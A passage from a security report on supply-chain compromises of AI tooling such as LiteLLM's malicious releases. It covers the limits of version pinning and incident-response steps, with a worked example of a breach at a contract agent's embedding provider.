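Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March. The image, a ready-to-run copy of LiteLLM's router, pins its packages, so the malicious releases never entered it. But FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

Pinning a component to a version label gives weak protection if someone can move the label. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Docker labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images during the October attack. The earlier attack on Trivy also worked by moving labels. Pinning to a hash avoids this problem.

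Pinning also preserves old flaws. In March LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier. LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed a security flaw in how its router checks API keys, which affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A user who pinned 1.82.6 on that advice and never updated would have avoided the malware but would still have this flaw.

Someone also has to decide when a new version is safe enough to pin. A valid signature isn't enough, because LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious October version. Dholakia and Jaff planned to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. Waiting 24 hours would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. It would probably have avoided the MemOS attack too, because Zanki's (2026) warning, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, appeared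 about seven hours after the first malicious version. It would have done much less against Apex, because one of its packages was still on npm four days after Elastic's report. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, and it works only if someone else examines the new version first.

Pinning a tool server's packages doesn't stop the remote models it calls from changing. FutureSearch has since moved its MCP server to machines it controls, so its users no longer install the server's packages. This protects their computers from another poisoned release, but they can no longer inspect the server to see which models it uses.

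### Six steps, for a package and for a remote model

How an operator checks whether it is affected depends on whether the compromised component is a package or a remote model. For a package, the operator can search SBOMs, lock files, download caches and build logs. When attackers compromised Mistral AI's Python package in May, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) could rule out any effect on LiteLLM, because LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's service without using the package. If the attackers had breached the service instead, a search for the package would have given a false all-clear. For a remote model, the operator has to search its dependency record for the provider's name, then ask every vendor with an "unknown" entry whether it uses that provider. A breach at a provider may also have no version number to search for.

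An operator can uninstall a compromised package and clear the download cache so that the same version doesn't come back. LiteLLM also advises keeping evidence for investigators. If the compromised component is a hidden model, the operator usually has to switch off the whole tool or ask the vendor to use another model. Blocking the model provider's address works only if the tool runs on the operator's own machines. The operator should decide in advance what the agent will do without each tool. For example, an agent that can't read a scanned contract should pass it to a person instead of guessing.

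**Replacing credentials** should follow the cut-off, since malware that is still running could steal the new ones too. After a package attack, the operator must replace every credential the affected machine could reach and cancel the old ones. The October attacker's speed leaves little time for this, and LiteLLM's forgotten key is a good reason for a second person to confirm each cancellation. A hidden model's provider normally holds the tool vendor's key, so the vendor must replace that one. The operator's own credentials are at risk if they appeared in text the tool sent, such as a password in a scanned document.

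The operator needs to work out which data the compromised component may have exposed. A compromised package may have read anything its host program could read. For a remote model, the operator's log of tool calls gives an upper limit on what was exposed, but only the vendor's log can show which calls reached the breached provider. If the vendor kept no log, the operator has to assume that every call did. The operator may also need to check calls made well before the breach, because the attacker may have read stored requests.

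Operators should follow independent security advisories as well as official channels, which can fail during an attack. In March, someone closed the public report on LiteLLM's own GitHub page, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that attackers had very likely taken over the owner's account. If a breach involves personal data, the GDPR generally gives a controller 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely. With a hidden model, the operator may need the vendor to identify the provider and the dates before it can describe the breach properly, but it can send the regulator a first notice and add those details later.

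Restoring a known version is harder for a remote model than for a software package. LiteLLM published hashes of the releases it had checked, so users could confirm that they were reinstalling a clean one. With a remote model, the operator can't reinstall an old copy. The vendor may offer a dated version, but it may run at the same breached provider. Moving to another model creates a new configuration, which needs a full retest.

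### A breach at the contract agent's embedding provider

Suppose the company that runs the memory store's embedding model announces a breach on 15 October. From 1 to 10 October, an attacker could read the company's stored requests, which it keeps for 30 days, and its customers' API keys. The operator has its own account with the company. The contract agent has handled 20 contracts each working day for a year, about 5,000 in all, and sends the text of each new one to the company.

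| Step | With a dependency record | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the tool | Minutes after the announcement | 5 November, after an unexpected bill |
| Cut it off | 15 October | 5 November |
| Replace the key | 15 October | 5 November, after up to five weeks of possible misuse |
| Find the exposed text | 580 contracts | Up to 5,000 at first |
| Notify | Within 72 hours of the announcement | At least three weeks after it |
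| Restore | Model name and test results available | Operator must first identify the model |

With the record, the operator can search for the provider's name and find the memory store. The record also shows that the translator may use an open model, but not which company runs it, so the operator asks the translator's vendor whether its router sent anything to the breached provider. In the meantime, the operator switches off the memory store. The agent can still review contracts, but it can't compare them with earlier ones, so each review needs a note about the missing comparison.

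On 1 October the provider still held requests dating back to 1 September. The exposed period therefore runs from 1 September to 10 October, which covers 29 working days and 580 contracts. The operator would have found only 140 if it had counted just the days of the breach. The operator checks all 580 contracts for personal data and for confidentiality terms that require it to notify the other party. It also checks the provider's usage records, because the attacker could have used the stolen key until the operator cancelled it.

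The operator can restore the memory store fairly quickly if the embedding model is open. It can run its own copy, compare a few results with the stored numbers and keep using the stored numbers if they match. If the model is closed, the operator may have to move to another one and process all 5,000 contracts again. At ten pages per contract and 600 tokens per page, that is 30 million tokens, which would cost $3 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million, far less than retesting the agent.

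Without the record, the operator may look in the wrong place. Its staff know that the memory store runs on the company's own machines, so they assume its data stays there. They write to the vendors of the three remote tools, who reply that they don't use the breached provider. The provider's warning has gone to an engineer who opened the account and has since left. The operator discovers the mistake only on 5 November, when the finance department questions a bill for requests the agent never made.

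By then the provider has deleted the requests it received before 6 October, so it can no longer confirm most of the text that was exposed. The operator can reconstruct much of it from its own log of tool calls, once it knows the dates and the storage period. The operator may argue that it learned of the breach only on 5 November, but a regulator could reasonably ask why nobody was reading the provider's emails.

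A breach at the parser's vision model provider would be harder to handle, even with a record, because the account with that provider belongs to the vendor. The operator knows the provider's name from the vendor's subprocessor list, so it could switch off the parser on the first day. But it would need the vendor to replace the key, say how long the provider stored the pages and check its logs for the operator's requests. Until the vendor answered, the operator would have to treat every page it had sent to the parser as exposed.
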